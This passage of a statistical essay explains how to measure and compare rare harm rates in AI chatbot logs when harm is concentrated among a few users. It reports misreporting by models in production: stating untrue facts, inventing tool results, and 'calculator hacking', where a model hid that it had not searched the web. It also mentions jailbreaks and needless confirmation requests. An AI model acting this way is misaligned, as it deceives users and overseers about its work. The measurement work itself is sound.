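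*Measuring Average Treatment Effect from Heavy-tailed Data* (2019) notes that online companies' samples, often in the millions, are normally large enough to rely on the normal curve, but that problems arise with measures such as customer spending. *Beyond Normality* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for how many users a comparison of two groups needs to keep the false positive rate in each direction within one percentage point of its nominal 2.5%. The number depends on how skewed the data are and how unequal the groups are in size. On one video platform, where 5% to 10% of users published 60% to 70% of the videos, the comparison needed about 35,000 users when one group was five times as large as the other. For some other measures, such as the number of fans following a streamer, it could need hundreds of millions.

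### Evidence from A/A tests

An A/A test is an experiment that treats both groups identically, so any difference between them is due to chance. Analysts use these tests to check their statistics. They divide the difference between the groups by its standard error to get a z-statistic, and over many A/A tests the z-statistics should follow the normal curve.

*Variance Reduction for Heavy-Tailed Monetization Metrics in Ranking Experiments via Post-Stratification* (Pokharna, Jeunen and colleagues, 2026) reports thousands of simulated A/A tests on data from ShareChat, an Indian social media company. The tests measured how much each user spent on virtual currency, which people can give to livestreamers. The top 0.01% of users dominated the variance of this metric. When the tests used 1% to 20% of the platform's traffic, the z-statistics departed visibly from the normal curve. The fit was still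 incomplete at 30% and became satisfactory only at 50%.

Pokharna and colleagues found too few false positives, whereas Müller's simulations produced too many. About 2% to 4% of the tests were significant, instead of 5%, though they also give figures of 1% and 1–7% for the same metric in other checks, so the exact rate is unclear. This can happen when two groups are the same size and one spender outweighs everybody else. That person raises the difference between the groups and its standard error by almost the same amount, so the z-statistic is close to 1 or −1, and significance requires 1.96. A heavy tail can therefore make a comparison of equal-sized groups too cautious, even though it makes an interval around a single average too narrow. Pokharna and colleagues point out that a test like this will also miss most real effects.

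These are sales data, and no AI developer seems to have published similar tests for a harm rate. Counts of harmful conversations could have a lighter tail than spending, because rate limits restrict how many conversations each user can have, or a heavier tail, if the heaviest users also use the model most harmfully.

Unequal groups produce a different error, and developers often have unequal groups because they try a change on a small share of users first. Gong and colleagues ran 10,000 A/A tests on the video-publishing data, with 9,000 users split five to one. The larger group came out significantly higher about 5.0% of the time and significantly lower only 1.2% of the time, when each figure should have been 2.5%. An analyst who checked only the total might see nothing wrong, because 6.2% is close to the expected 5%. The smaller group is more likely to lack its share of heavy users, and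 when it does, its average and its standard error are both too low. If harmful conversations are similarly skewed, a developer who tries a filter that has no effect on a small group of users is about four times as likely to find a significant fall in harm as a significant rise.

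## How uncertain is a measured rate of rare harm?

Even if every user sent the same number of messages, a harm rate based on ten harmful conversations would be uncertain, because another sample of the same size could easily contain six or fifteen. Grading more conversations reduces this uncertainty, but not the uncertainty that comes from differences between users. Whether the latter matters depends on what the rate is supposed to describe.

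### Counting rare events

When harm is rare and the sample is large, the number of harmful conversations in the sample closely follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. If the expected count is 10, the standard deviation is √10, or about 3.2. The relative error, which is the standard error divided by the rate, is therefore about one over the square root of the number of harmful conversations found. It is about 32% if the sample contains 10 harmful conversations and 10% if it contains 100. At a rate of 5 per 100,000, an analyst would have to grade about two million conversations to find 100 harmful ones.

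YouTube has the same difficulty measuring the rate of videos that break its rules. Liu, in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, gives a working figure of roughly 100 violating videos in the sample to keep the relative error to at most 20%. The 20% seems to be the half-width of a 95% interval, since 1.96/√100 is about 20%.

The usual interval, the count plus or minus 1.96 times its square root, is unreliable when the count is low. Suppose samples of a given size contain 10 harmful conversations on average, but one happens to contain 5. The usual interval for that sample runs from 0.6 to 9.4 and misses the true average, because the low count also makes the standard error too small.

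The exact Poisson interval is calculated directly from Poisson probabilities, without a standard error. For a count of 10, the lower limit is the average at which 10 or more events would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the average at which 10 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable* lists these limits as 4.80 and 18.39. For a count of 5, the interval is 1.62 to 11.67, which includes 10. Some approximations are nearly as good. For 10 events, the Wilson interval, a common choice for proportions, runs from about 5.4 to 18.4.

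The same sample can measure one harm well and another badly. Williams and colleagues published GPT-5.2's rates for 20 kinds of failure, all from one sample of about 200,000 conversations. The counts and intervals below are approximate because they are calculated from four of those rates and the rounded sample size.

| Failure | Rate per 100,000 turns | Implied count | Relative error | Exact 95% interval for the rate |
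|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating as fact something the model's own reasoning indicates is untrue | 267.7 | 535 | 4% | 245 to 291 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 177 | 8% | 76 to 103 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.0 | 10 | 32% | 2.4 to 9.2 |
| Help for or praise of extremism | 0.8 | 2 | 70% | 0.1 to 3.6 |

The rate for fabricated facts is precise enough for most purposes. For extremism, the top of the interval is about 30 times the bottom.

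### When the sample contains no harm

If a sample contains no harmful conversations, the measured rate is zero and the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which would imply certainty. Liu reports that for YouTube's rarer violations, most uniform samples contain no violating videos.

The *rule of three* gives a more sensible answer. If the true rate is p, the chance that all n conversations in a sample are harmless is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np). This chance falls to 5% when np is 3, so the one-sided 95% upper limit on the rate is 3/n. (The table of exact limits gives 3.69 instead of 3 because a two-sided 95% interval sets the upper limit where this chance is 2.5%.) A sample of 200,000 conversations with no harmful ones is compatible with a rate of up to 1.5 per 100,000. The detection limit that Sheahan and Carroll gave for 100,000 conversations, about 0.003%, is also 3/n.

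*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that a new kind of operation had no complications. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators also require the rule when a side effect hasn't appeared in any trial.

A forecaster may need a best guess rather than an upper limit. Williams and colleagues add half an event to every count before using it as a forecast, so zero in 200,000 becomes 0.25 per 100,000. They do this because their scoring method would give a forecast of zero an infinite penalty if a single failure then occurred.

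### This log or users in general?

All of these intervals assume that the graded conversations are independent. Whether that is reasonable depends on the question.

Suppose a log holds 100 million conversations, of which 5,000 are harmful, and an analyst grades a random sample of 200,000. Each draw has a 5 in 100,000 chance of being harmful, so the sample contains 10 harmful conversations on average, with a standard deviation of 3.2. These figures are the same whether 5,000 different people had one harmful conversation each or a single automated account had all 5,000. The ordinary binomial error is therefore correct for the rate in this particular log, however concentrated the harm is.

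This holds only if the analyst samples conversations or replies uniformly, as Williams and colleagues did with users' turns. An analyst who sampled 0.2% of users and graded everything they sent would almost always miss the automated account and measure a rate of zero.

When a measured harm rate depends heavily on one account, a forecast of next month's rate is less certain because that account may not return. Such concentration also adds uncertainty to claims about how the model behaves with people in general, because this month's users are only a sample of the people those claims cover.

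Economists have long argued about when to allow for such groups. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, concluded that the answer depends on how the researcher obtained the data and wants to use it, and that the data alone can't settle it. They simulated a population of 10 million people in 100 equal groups. A treatment raised the outcome by 1 in half the groups and lowered it by 1 in the other half, so its average effect was zero. They repeatedly sampled 1% of the people and calculated both ordinary and clustered standard errors.

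The clustered standard errors were about seven times as large as the ordinary ones (0.051 against 0.007). They were too large, since the clustered 95% intervals contained the true effect every time, while the ordinary ones contained it 95% of the time, as they should. The ordinary errors were right because the sample included every group in the population. If the researchers had instead drawn people from only 100 of 1,000 groups, the clustered errors would have been right. Abadie and colleagues say that both are correct "but for different estimands", meaning different quantities to be estimated.

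Companies that run online experiments usually want conclusions about users in general. Jin and Ba (2022), in *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments*, use the example of clicks per page view. One person's page views resemble each other, so the analyst can treat different users' totals as independent, but not individual page views. Jin and Ba therefore treat the click rate as the average number of clicks per user divided by the average number of page views per user. A harm rate per conversation is likewise the average number of harmful conversations per user divided by the average number of all conversations per user.

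### A formula with two terms

A formula combines the error from rarity with the error from differences between users. Suppose each user has an underlying harm rate, the long-run share of that user's conversations that are harmful. Let p be the average of these rates, and let c be their standard deviation divided by p. If all users have the same rate, c is 0. If one user in ten causes all the harm, and those users have equal rates, c is 3.

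Let m be the number of graded conversations and K the effective number of users. (K stood for a count of harmful items when the harm rate was defined as K/N, but here it always refers to users.) The measured rate can differ from p for two reasons:

- The users in the log may be more or less harmful than average. When users' rates have a standard deviation of s, this contributes a variance of s²/K. Here s is cp, so the variance is c²p²/K.
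- The graded sample may contain more or less harm than the log it came from. For a rare harm, this contributes a variance of about p/m.

The two errors are independent, so their variances add. Dividing the total by p² gives

squared relative error = 1/(mp) + c²/K.

The rarity term, 1/(mp), is one over the number of harmful conversations the analyst should expect to find. Grading more conversations reduces this term but not the user term, c²/K, which doesn't contain m. The analyst can drop the user term when estimating the rate in one fixed log.

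Medical researchers use an equivalent formula for trials that assign whole clinics or villages, rather than individual patients, to a treatment. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015) gives a version for outcomes measured as rates. Each village contributes the same two terms as a user does here, with person-years in place of conversations.

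The formula rests on several assumptions:

- Users' harm rates are unrelated to how much they use the model. This is the most doubtful assumption.
- Users behave independently. If a trick for getting around the model's refusals spreads on a forum, thousands of users may become more harmful in the same week.
- The sample is small compared with the log. Otherwise the rarity term overstates the error in the log's own rate, which falls to zero when the analyst grades everything.
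- c describes underlying rates, not observed ones. A user with a single conversation has an observed rate of either 0% or 100%, so observed rates are much more spread out than underlying ones.

The formula also measures the distance from the long-run average, not from next month's actual rate. If next month's users are all new and their traffic is just as concentrated, a forecast has a second user term, for a total of 2c²/K. If exactly the same people return with the same habits, the forecast has no user term. Most services probably fall between these extremes.

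### Three cases

Suppose the harm rate is 5 per 100,000 and the analyst grades 200,000 conversations. The sample should then contain 10 harmful conversations, and the rarity term is 0.1.

In the first case, c is 3 and K is 36, about the effective number of clients for Alibaba's cheapest general-purpose model. The user term is 9/36, or 0.25. The two terms add up to 0.35, so the relative error is the square root of 0.35, or 59%. In the second case, c is still 3 but K is 10,000, so the user term is only 0.0009 and almost all of the error comes from rarity.

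In the third case, K is also 10,000, but only one user in 1,000 causes any harm, and those users all have the same harm rate. If a fraction q of users causes all the harm in this way, c² is (1 − q)/q, which is about 1,000 here. The user term is then 0.1, the same as the rarity term.

| Case | 200,000 graded | 2 million graded | Unlimited grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 3, K = 36 | 59% | 51% | 50% |
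| c = 3, K = 10,000 | 32% | 10% | 3% |
| 1 user in 1,000 causes all the harm, K = 10,000 | 45% | 33% | 32% |

Grading another 1.8 million conversations would be nearly a waste of money in the first case for anyone interested in future traffic, but would cut the error by two thirds in the second. More grading helps little once m passes K/(c²p), where the two terms are equal. That point is 80,000 conversations in the first case, about 22 million in the second and 200,000 in the third.

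In the third case, 10,000 users are equally active and one in 1,000 is harmful, so the log should contain 10 harmful users. The user term is one over that number, just as the rarity term is one over the number of harmful conversations. An estimate based on 10 harmful users is therefore about as uncertain as one based on 10 harmful conversations, even if those users had thousands of harmful conversations between them.

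The rule of three also applies to users. If an analyst grades every conversation of 1,000 equally active users and finds nothing harmful, up to three in 1,000 people in the wider population could still be harmful users, no matter how many conversations the analyst graded.

The formula stops being useful when there are very few effective users, because no single margin of error describes the possible results well. If one client in 1,000 causes all the harm and a log has 36 equally active clients, the formula gives a relative error of over 500%. About 96% of such logs would contain no harmful client and have a rate of zero. Most of the others would contain one harmful client and have a rate about 28 times the long-run average.

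Differences between users matter less for a large consumer chatbot. The rate-limited log of 100 million users described earlier has an effective number of around 850,000 users. Even if one user in 1,000 causes all the harm, the user term adds almost nothing to the error from ten harmful conversations. The binomial error bars that Williams and colleagues publish may therefore be about right for ChatGPT users in general, at least with respect to differences between users. They would be much too narrow if only one user in a million caused the harm, because the effective number of harmful users would then be less than one.

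### The design effect

Statisticians often use a *design effect* to describe how much precision an estimate loses when observations are similar. It is the true variance of the estimate divided by the variance it would have if the observations were independent. The standard formula in Rutterford and colleagues is 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of people in each cluster and ρ, the intracluster correlation, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters.

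In a usage log, each user is a cluster, and m/K is the number of graded conversations per effective user. The variance between users is c²p² and the total variance of a rare yes-or-no label is about p, so ρ is about c²p. The design effect is then about 1 + (m/K)c²p, which equals the two-term formula divided by its rarity term.

In the case with 36 effective users, ρ is 9 × 0.00005, or 0.00045. With about 5,600 graded conversations per effective user, even this correlation, which an analyst would probably ignore, produces a design effect of 3.5. The 200,000 conversations are therefore only as informative as 57,000 independent ones.

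The correlation is tiny because the harm is rare, not because users are alike. For a user with 50 times the average harm rate, 99.75% of conversations are still harmless, so knowing who the user is barely helps to predict whether a particular conversation is harmful. If one user in 1,000 causes all the harm, which is about as concentrated as most developers would fear, ρ is only 0.05.

Hospital data show the same pattern. *Intraclass correlation coefficients in the Brazilian network for surveillance* reports correlations within hospitals for severe complications of pregnancy. Placental abruption (prevalence 5.7%) had a correlation of 0.016 and a design effect of 9.55, while acute fatty liver (prevalence 0.2%) had a correlation of 0.005 and a design effect of 1.59. Converting each correlation into c gives about 0.5 for abruption and 1.6 for fatty liver, so relative to its prevalence, the rarer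 condition varied about three times as much between hospitals, even though its correlation was lower. The fatty liver figure is rough, because the interval for its correlation runs from 0.001 to 0.010.

For this reason, c is usually easier to interpret than ρ when harm is rare. Rutterford and colleagues give similar advice for trials with yes-or-no outcomes, recommending the intracluster correlation unless the proportion is very small.

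### When the heaviest users cause the most harm

If harmful users also send more traffic than others, c²/K can be far too low. Treating the harm rate as a ratio of two sums over users, as Jin and Ba do with clicks, gives a more general version of the user term. This version is the sum, over all users, of the squared difference between each user's share of all harm and their share of all traffic. When users' harm rates are unrelated to their traffic volume, this sum is c²/K on average.

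Suppose one automated account sends 1% of the traffic and has half of the harmful conversations, while a million ordinary users split the remaining traffic and harmful conversations equally. The effective number of users is about 10,000. With c = 3, the simple formula gives an error of 3% from user differences. The general version gives a squared error of (0.50 − 0.01)², or 0.24, so the error is 49%. Half of the harm rate depends on whether this account stays, even though its share of traffic is too small to look alarming.

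A large harmless client also adds to the error. Suppose a client sends 30% of the traffic and never causes harm. If it left, every other client's share of the traffic would grow, and the harm rate would rise by 43% even if their behavior stayed the same.

Even a small number of harmful conversations can reveal this kind of concentration. If one account causes half of all harm, ten randomly sampled harmful conversations have only about a 1% chance of including fewer than two from that account. An analyst who counts the users behind the ten therefore has a good chance of noticing the concentration, but this requires knowing which conversations share a user. Williams and colleagues worked with data from which OpenAI had removed account-linked identifiers to protect privacy, so they could not have made this check on the graded sample. OpenAI could count the users before removing the identifiers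 and publish only the result. The count would not detect a heavy abuser who appears later.

### OpenAI's detection threshold

Before looking at production data for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues also registered the hypothesis that ChatGPT traffic would contain no new kind of misaligned behavior above a threshold rate. With a sample of about 700,000 conversations, that threshold was 2.86 per 100,000 (0.00286%).

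To calculate the threshold, they assumed that their audit would always find a new type of failure that occurred at least 10 times in the sample. They also assumed that there were at most 10 new types and accepted a 5% chance of missing at least one. Each type could then have at most a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than 10 times. According to the Poisson table, that requires an average of 20 occurrences in the sample of 700,000, a rate of 0.00286%. If one occurrence had been enough and there had been only one new type, the rule of three would have given a threshold of 0.0004%.

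The audit found no new type of failure, which is consistent with the hypothesis. But a new failure as rare as GPT-5.2's help for extremism (0.8 per 100,000) would have been well below the threshold. The assumption of a perfect audit is also hard to check. Williams and colleagues showed that their method would have caught "calculator hacking", in which a model used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. They call this limited evidence because it covers only one fairly common behavior.

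The calculation also treats the sampled replies as independent. This is reasonable for the two weeks sampled, 12 to 26 March 2026, even if one user encountered every failure, because the replies were sampled uniformly. But the calculation doesn't account for the possibility that unusually few of the users who trigger the failure were active in those two weeks.

Suppose a new failure occurs only in one unusual kind of automated workflow, its long-run rate is exactly at the threshold, and an average of three equally active accounts run that workflow in a two-week period. About 5% of two-week periods would have no such account, and many others would have only one or two. The chance that the sample contains fewer than 10 failures is then about 21%, rather than 0.5%. With an average of 300 such accounts, it would be below 1%.

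Calculator hacking seems to have come from the model's own tendencies and not from an unusual group of users. If most new failures are like that, they should appear across many accounts, and assuming independence would cause little error on a service as large as ChatGPT. An API provider whose traffic is as concentrated as Alibaba's should be more careful, because a failure triggered by one client's system prompt could be absent from one two-week sample and common in the next.

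## How large an effect can logs distinguish from noise?

If a failure can be absent from one sample and common in the next, a lower rate this month doesn't prove that a new filter worked. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true change that a comparison of two rates would probably detect. For rare harms, this minimum is often larger than any effect the developer could realistically hope for.

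### How many harmful conversations a comparison needs

Suppose a developer grades the same number of conversations from a control group using the old system and a treatment group using the new one. The expected number of harmful conversations in the control group is A. If the new system cuts the harm rate by a fraction r, the expected number in the treatment group is A(1 − r), so the expected difference is Ar. Each count is roughly Poisson, with a variance equal to its mean, so the variance of the difference is A + A(1 − r), or A(2 − r).

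The measured difference is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. By convention, experimenters want an 80% chance of reaching that point when the effect is real, which they call 80% power. The measured difference has an 80% chance of being no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true one. The true difference therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

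Ar = 2.80 × √(A(2 − r)), which gives A = 7.85(2 − r)/r².

| True reduction | Harmful conversations needed in the control group | Conversations per group at 5 per 100,000 | The same with a design effect of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47 | 0.9 million | 2.8 million |
| 20% | 353 | 7.1 million | 21 million |
| 10% | 1,490 | 30 million | 89 million |

Because r is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many conversations. The formula can also be solved for the minimum detectable effect. With ten harmful conversations in the control group, about as many as GPT-5.2's sample contained for self-harm, that effect is a reduction of about 92%.

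The last column assumes that a larger sample brings in more users. If it only adds conversations from the same users, the user term in the two-term formula limits what the comparison can detect. Suppose the two groups contain different users, the intervention cuts everyone's harm rate by the same fraction, and the developer grades everything. Then only the user term remains, and each group needs an effective number of users of at least

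K = 7.85c²(1 + (1 − r)²)/r².

Detecting a 20% reduction when c = 3 takes about 2,900 effective users per group. Alibaba's cheapest general-purpose model had about 36 effective clients. With 36 in each group, even a filter that eliminated the harm completely would have only about a 50% chance of producing a significant result. If one user in 1,000 causes all the harm, each group needs about 320,000 effective users, about 320 of them harmful. Detecting a 20% reduction therefore requires more than 300 harmful users as well as more than 300 harmful conversations.

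### From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues published production rates for GPT-5.2 Thinking and its successor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, from samples of about 200,000 and 700,000 conversations. They did not test whether the differences between the two models' rates were statistically significant. The z-statistics below use their rates and rounded sample sizes, and assume that conversations are independent. The main figures use a separate standard error for each rate. The figures in parentheses use one common rate estimated from both samples, which is also a standard way to test for a difference.

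| Failure | GPT-5.2, per 100,000 | GPT-5.4, per 100,000 | Implied counts | z | Design effect at which significance is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.0 | 3.7 | 10 and 26 | 0.75 (0.8) | Not significant |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 50 and 111 | 2.3 (2.7) | 1.4 (1.8) |
| Hateful content | 17.8 | 39.0 | 36 and 273 | 5.6 (4.5) | 8 (5.3) |

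The self-harm figures are very weak evidence about whether the newer model is safer. A 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 4.7 per 100,000 to a rise of 2.1. Grading more GPT-5.4 conversations would not have helped much, because most of the uncertainty comes from the GPT-5.2 rate, which is based on only ten failures. OpenAI would need to grade about four million conversations for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 5.0 to 3.7 per 100,000.

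The fall in help with violent wrongdoing is significant, but not by much. Whether a design effect of 1.4 is plausible depends on the claim. For the claim that the two logs had different rates, the design effect is 1, because Williams and colleagues sampled turns uniformly. For a claim about how the two models behave with users in general, the design effect depends on how concentrated the harm is among users. Suppose each period had 850,000 effective users, as in the rate-limited log described earlier, and the two sets of users were unrelated. The fall would stay significant if one user in 1,000 caused all the harm, but it would be borderline if one in 10,000 did, because the design effect would then be about 1.7. The rise in hateful content would be significant in both cases.

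Williams and colleagues also tracked 20 categories of failure, so we should expect about one to be significant at the 5% level by chance, even if none had changed. A simple correction divides that level by 20, which raises the required z from 1.96 to 3.02. The rise in hateful content is still significant after this correction, but the fall in violent wrongdoing is not.

Chance can't explain all of the changes, however. Under the same calculation for all 20 categories, 12 or 13 of the changes are significant, depending on the method, and seven pass the stricter standard with both methods. The rate at which the model misstated or invented its tools' results rose from 65 to 206.8 per 100,000, while needless requests for confirmation fell from 45 to 17.6. So samples of this size can detect many changes in production rates, but they can't show that the new model caused them. Williams and colleagues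 found that rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between models.

### Assigning users at random

GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4's rates come from different periods, so anything else that changed between those periods could explain a difference in the rates. An experiment avoids this by running both systems at once and randomly assigning each user to one. *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data* (Bakshy and Eckles, 2013) describes a common way to do this at Facebook. A program combines each user's ID with another number, applies a hash function to the result and uses the output to choose the group. Each user always gets the same group, and the assignment doesn't depend on their behavior.

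Random assignment removes bias, meaning that neither group is more harmful on average across all possible assignments. But the developer gets only one assignment, in which the groups can differ considerably. *The risks and rewards of covariate adjustment in randomized trials* gives an example from a trial of a treatment for fluid around the lungs. By chance, the treated patients started with more fluid (an average of 47, against 39 for the others), which made the treatment look better. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated effect from −12.3 to −7.6. Developers can similarly adjust for users' past behavior.

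Before-and-after comparisons can be less noisy than experiments, because many of the same people appear in both periods. *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics* (Deng, Knoblich and Lu, 2018) gives the variance of a change between two weeks as the sum of the two weeks' variances minus twice their covariance. If a heavy abuser is equally active in both weeks, the abuser raises both rates and largely cancels out of the difference. In an experiment, the same person is in only one group and can distort the comparison. However, other changes between the two periods can bias a before-and-after comparison.

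To calculate the covariance, an analyst has to know which conversations in the two periods came from the same user. Not everyone appears in both weeks, and using only those who do would favor active users. Deng and colleagues therefore keep everyone who appeared in either week and record a zero for any week a person missed. This was impossible with Williams and colleagues' data, which had no account identifiers.

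Short experiments also give extra weight to heavy users. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (2019) points out that light users are less likely to show up during an experiment, so participants are more active than the population as a whole. If a filter works well on occasional users and badly on persistent ones, a three-day trial may underestimate how many people it would eventually help.

Pinterest runs experiments on something close to a harm rate. Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, measured the share of views that went to certain categories of content, using language models to label a sample from each group. An experiment with a stricter filter cut one category's share from 3.61% to 2.91%, which was clearly significant. In another experiment, which targeted only part of that category, the shares were 3.83% and 3.67%, with a p-value of about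 0.31. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if there is no effect.)

The power formula explains the second result. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 4% reduction, each group needs about 9,600 views of the targeted content, or 250,000 labeled views in total. Xu and colleagues report confidence intervals as wide as those from about 80,000 independent views. At a harm rate of 5 per 100,000, detecting the same 4% reduction would require about 190 million graded conversations in each group.

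Xu and colleagues then found the small effect with another method. They used a cheaper classifier to estimate the daily difference between the groups, then counted the days on which the treatment group had the lower share. The result was highly significant, but the test treats the days as independent even though the same people stayed in the same groups throughout. If one group happens to contain more people who view the targeted content, it may have a higher share every day even when the treatment does nothing. As a check, they applied the method to an experiment that only changed a menu icon, and found no significant effect for either of two categories. This is reassuring, but two comparisons are too few to establish a false positive rate.

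### Calculating the error by user

When an experiment assigns users at random, the error must also be calculated by user. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) describes the *delta method* as an especially popular way to do this. The method approximates the variance of a quantity calculated from other quantities by treating small changes in those inputs as having proportional effects. A harm rate per conversation is a ratio of two averages over users, and both averages vary with which users are in the group.

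To calculate the standard error of a harm rate, the analyst first multiplies each user's number of conversations by the group's overall harm rate to get that user's expected number of harmful conversations. The user's deviation is the actual number of harmful conversations minus the expected number. The analyst then squares the deviations, adds them up across users, takes the square root of the sum, and divides by the total number of conversations.

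Suppose ten users have 100 conversations each, and one of them has ten harmful conversations while the others have none. The overall rate is 1%, an average of one harmful conversation per user. The deviations from that average are 9 for the user with ten and −1 for each of the others, and their squares add up to 90. The standard error is √90/1,000, or 0.95 percentage points. The formula for independent conversations gives 0.31 points, about a third as much.

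Deng and colleagues tested the delta method on simulated data from 1,000 users, some of whom had many more observations than others. The true standard error of the estimates was 0.00895, and the delta method gave 0.00908. The formula for independent observations gave 0.00522 on average, implying a design effect of about 2.9. They recommend keeping users' volumes as equal as possible, because unequal volumes make small effects harder to detect.

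The *cluster bootstrap* is an alternative that needs no formula. The analyst gives each user a random weight, such as 0 or 2, applies it to everything the user did and recalculates the difference between the groups. Repeating this several hundred times shows how much the difference depends on who was included. Bakshy and Eckles tested the method with 500 A/A comparisons on each of three Facebook data sets, covering advertisements, search results and the news feed. With two weeks of search data, intervals calculated without grouping the data by user indicated a nonexistent effect almost half of the time, while intervals from the cluster bootstrap had about the right error rate.

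Ignoring that many observations come from the same user is a bigger mistake in longer experiments. Bakshy and Eckles calculated the average number of observations that shared a user with a given observation, or the number of observations per effective user. It ranged from 18.5 to 35.5 in the three data sets and grew roughly in proportion to the number of days. A developer who extends an experiment without accounting for users may therefore become more confident in a wrong answer.

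Data from different users can also be similar. In Facebook's data, many people saw the same advertisement. When Bakshy and Eckles simulated a treatment that helped some advertisements and hurt others, with no effect on average, a nominal 95% confidence interval that grouped the data only by user contained the true effect just 87.5% of the time. AI developers could have this problem with jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's refusals. If thousands of people copy the same three jailbreaks and a new model happens to refuse two of them, the change in the harm rate depends on three prompts, however many users there are.

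Calculating the error by user doesn't solve the problem of heavy tails. In one set of examples in *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data*, the usual cutoff of 1.96 gives a false positive rate of 5.3% when the tail exponent is 1.75, 8.7% when it is 1.5 and 25% when it is 1.25. The cluster bootstrap fails in these cases too.

A rate can also change because its denominator does. In Jin and Ba's example, a change harms a business by driving away its less active customers, yet revenue per customer rises. Similarly, if a strict filter annoys ordinary users and they have fewer harmless conversations, the harm rate can rise even if there are fewer harmful conversations. Jin and Ba advise testing the numerator and denominator separately, which for a filter means comparing harmful conversations per user and all conversations per user before interpreting the ratio.

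### One account with 30% of the harm

Suppose a log contains 1,000 harmful conversations. One account has 300 of them, and 700 other users have one each. The developer randomly assigns half of all users to a new filter that has no effect. About 350 of the 700 other users end up in each group, but all 300 of the single account's conversations fall in one group. That group therefore has about 650 harmful conversations, and the other has about 350.

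The filter appears to have cut harm by 46% if the account is in the control group, and to have raised it by 86% if the account is in the treatment group. The assignment is unbiased because the two results are equally likely, but neither is close to the truth.

Grading more conversations makes the false result look more certain. In a graded sample with 20 harmful conversations, the split is about 13 to 7, and a test that treats conversations as independent gives a z of 1.3. With 100 harmful conversations, the split is 65 to 35 and z is 3.0. With all 1,000, z is 9.5, which would normally be overwhelming evidence. Calculating the standard error by user corrects this. The account's deviation is about 300 and each of the other harmful users contributes about 1, so the standard error of the difference is √(300² + 700), or 301. The difference of 300 then has a z of 1.0.

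This example assumes that the account sends a negligible share of all traffic. If it accounted for 30% of both the traffic and the harm, its harm rate would be average and the two groups would have equal rates per conversation. An account distorts the comparison when its share of the harm is much larger than its share of the traffic.

An account with a share s of the harm can produce an apparent reduction of 2s/(1 + s), which is 18% for an account with a tenth of the harm and 67% for one with half. Several heavy users are less of a problem than one, because some will probably end up in each group. If ten accounts each had 3% of the harm, instead of one having 30%, the groups would typically differ by about 10% of all harm.

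The developer could instead assign each conversation at random. About 150 of the account's harmful conversations would then go to each group, and the typical difference would be about 32 rather than 300. But someone blocked by the new filter can open another conversation and get the old system, which makes the filter look less useful than if everyone had it. Business customers may also insist on consistent behavior. Jin and Ba note that experiments on business products usually have to assign whole contracts, because everyone under a contract must have the same features. For an API provider, that means assigning a few very large clients as whole units.

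### Permutation tests

A *permutation test* shows how large a difference random assignment alone could have produced. The analyst keeps each user's conversations as they are and randomly divides the users into two groups again, ignoring who had the new filter. The analyst repeats this several thousand times. The p-value is the share of random divisions in which the difference is at least as large as the observed one.

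In the example with the useless filter, every random division puts the account on one side, so the differences cluster around 300 and −300, with almost none near zero. About half are at least as large as the observed 300, which gives a p-value of about 0.5. A histogram with two separate humps also shows that one user largely determines the result. The analyst must shuffle users rather than conversations, because shuffling conversations would split the account's conversations between the two sides, and a difference of 300 would then almost never occur.

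The permutation test can also detect a real effect that the user-level z-statistic misses. Suppose the filter halves everyone's harmful conversations and the account is in the control group, so the counts are 650 for the control group and 175 for the filtered group. The difference of 475 is only 1.6 times its standard error, which isn't significant. But random divisions of these users almost always give differences within about 50 of either 300 or −300, so 475 is far outside the range expected by chance.

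| What the filter does | Group with the account | Harmful conversations, control and treatment | Apparent change | Permutation p-value | Change without the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Control | 650 and 350 | −46% | About 0.5 | None |
| Nothing | Treatment | 350 and 650 | +86% | About 0.5 | None |
| Halves harm | Control | 650 and 175 | −73% | Under 0.001 | −50% |
| Halves harm | Treatment | 350 and 325 | −7% | About 1 | −50% |

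In the last row, the filter prevents half of the harm in its group, including 150 harmful conversations by the account, yet the measured effect is almost zero. When an unlucky assignment hides an effect like this, a permutation test can't recover it.

When the developer has assigned users to groups at random, a permutation test has the correct false positive rate even if usage is very heavy-tailed, because it doesn't rely on the normal curve. This guarantee doesn't hold for a before-and-after comparison, because conversations weren't randomly assigned to January or March, so reshuffling them between the months doesn't reproduce other assignments that could have happened.

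### Removing one user at a time

For the last column of the table, the analyst removes each user in turn and recalculates the result. This check is simpler and also works for before-and-after comparisons. If the filter does nothing, removing the account changes the counts from 650 and 350 to 350 and 350, so the apparent effect disappears. Removing it when the filter halves harm leaves 350 and 175, which shows the true effect whichever group the account was in.

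A sound result should change little when any one group is left out of the data. In an example from *Cluster-Robust Inference*, leaving out one American state at a time produced estimates between −0.178 (without Minnesota) and −0.123 (without New York). The estimate stayed negative throughout, though its size depended somewhat on which state was left out.

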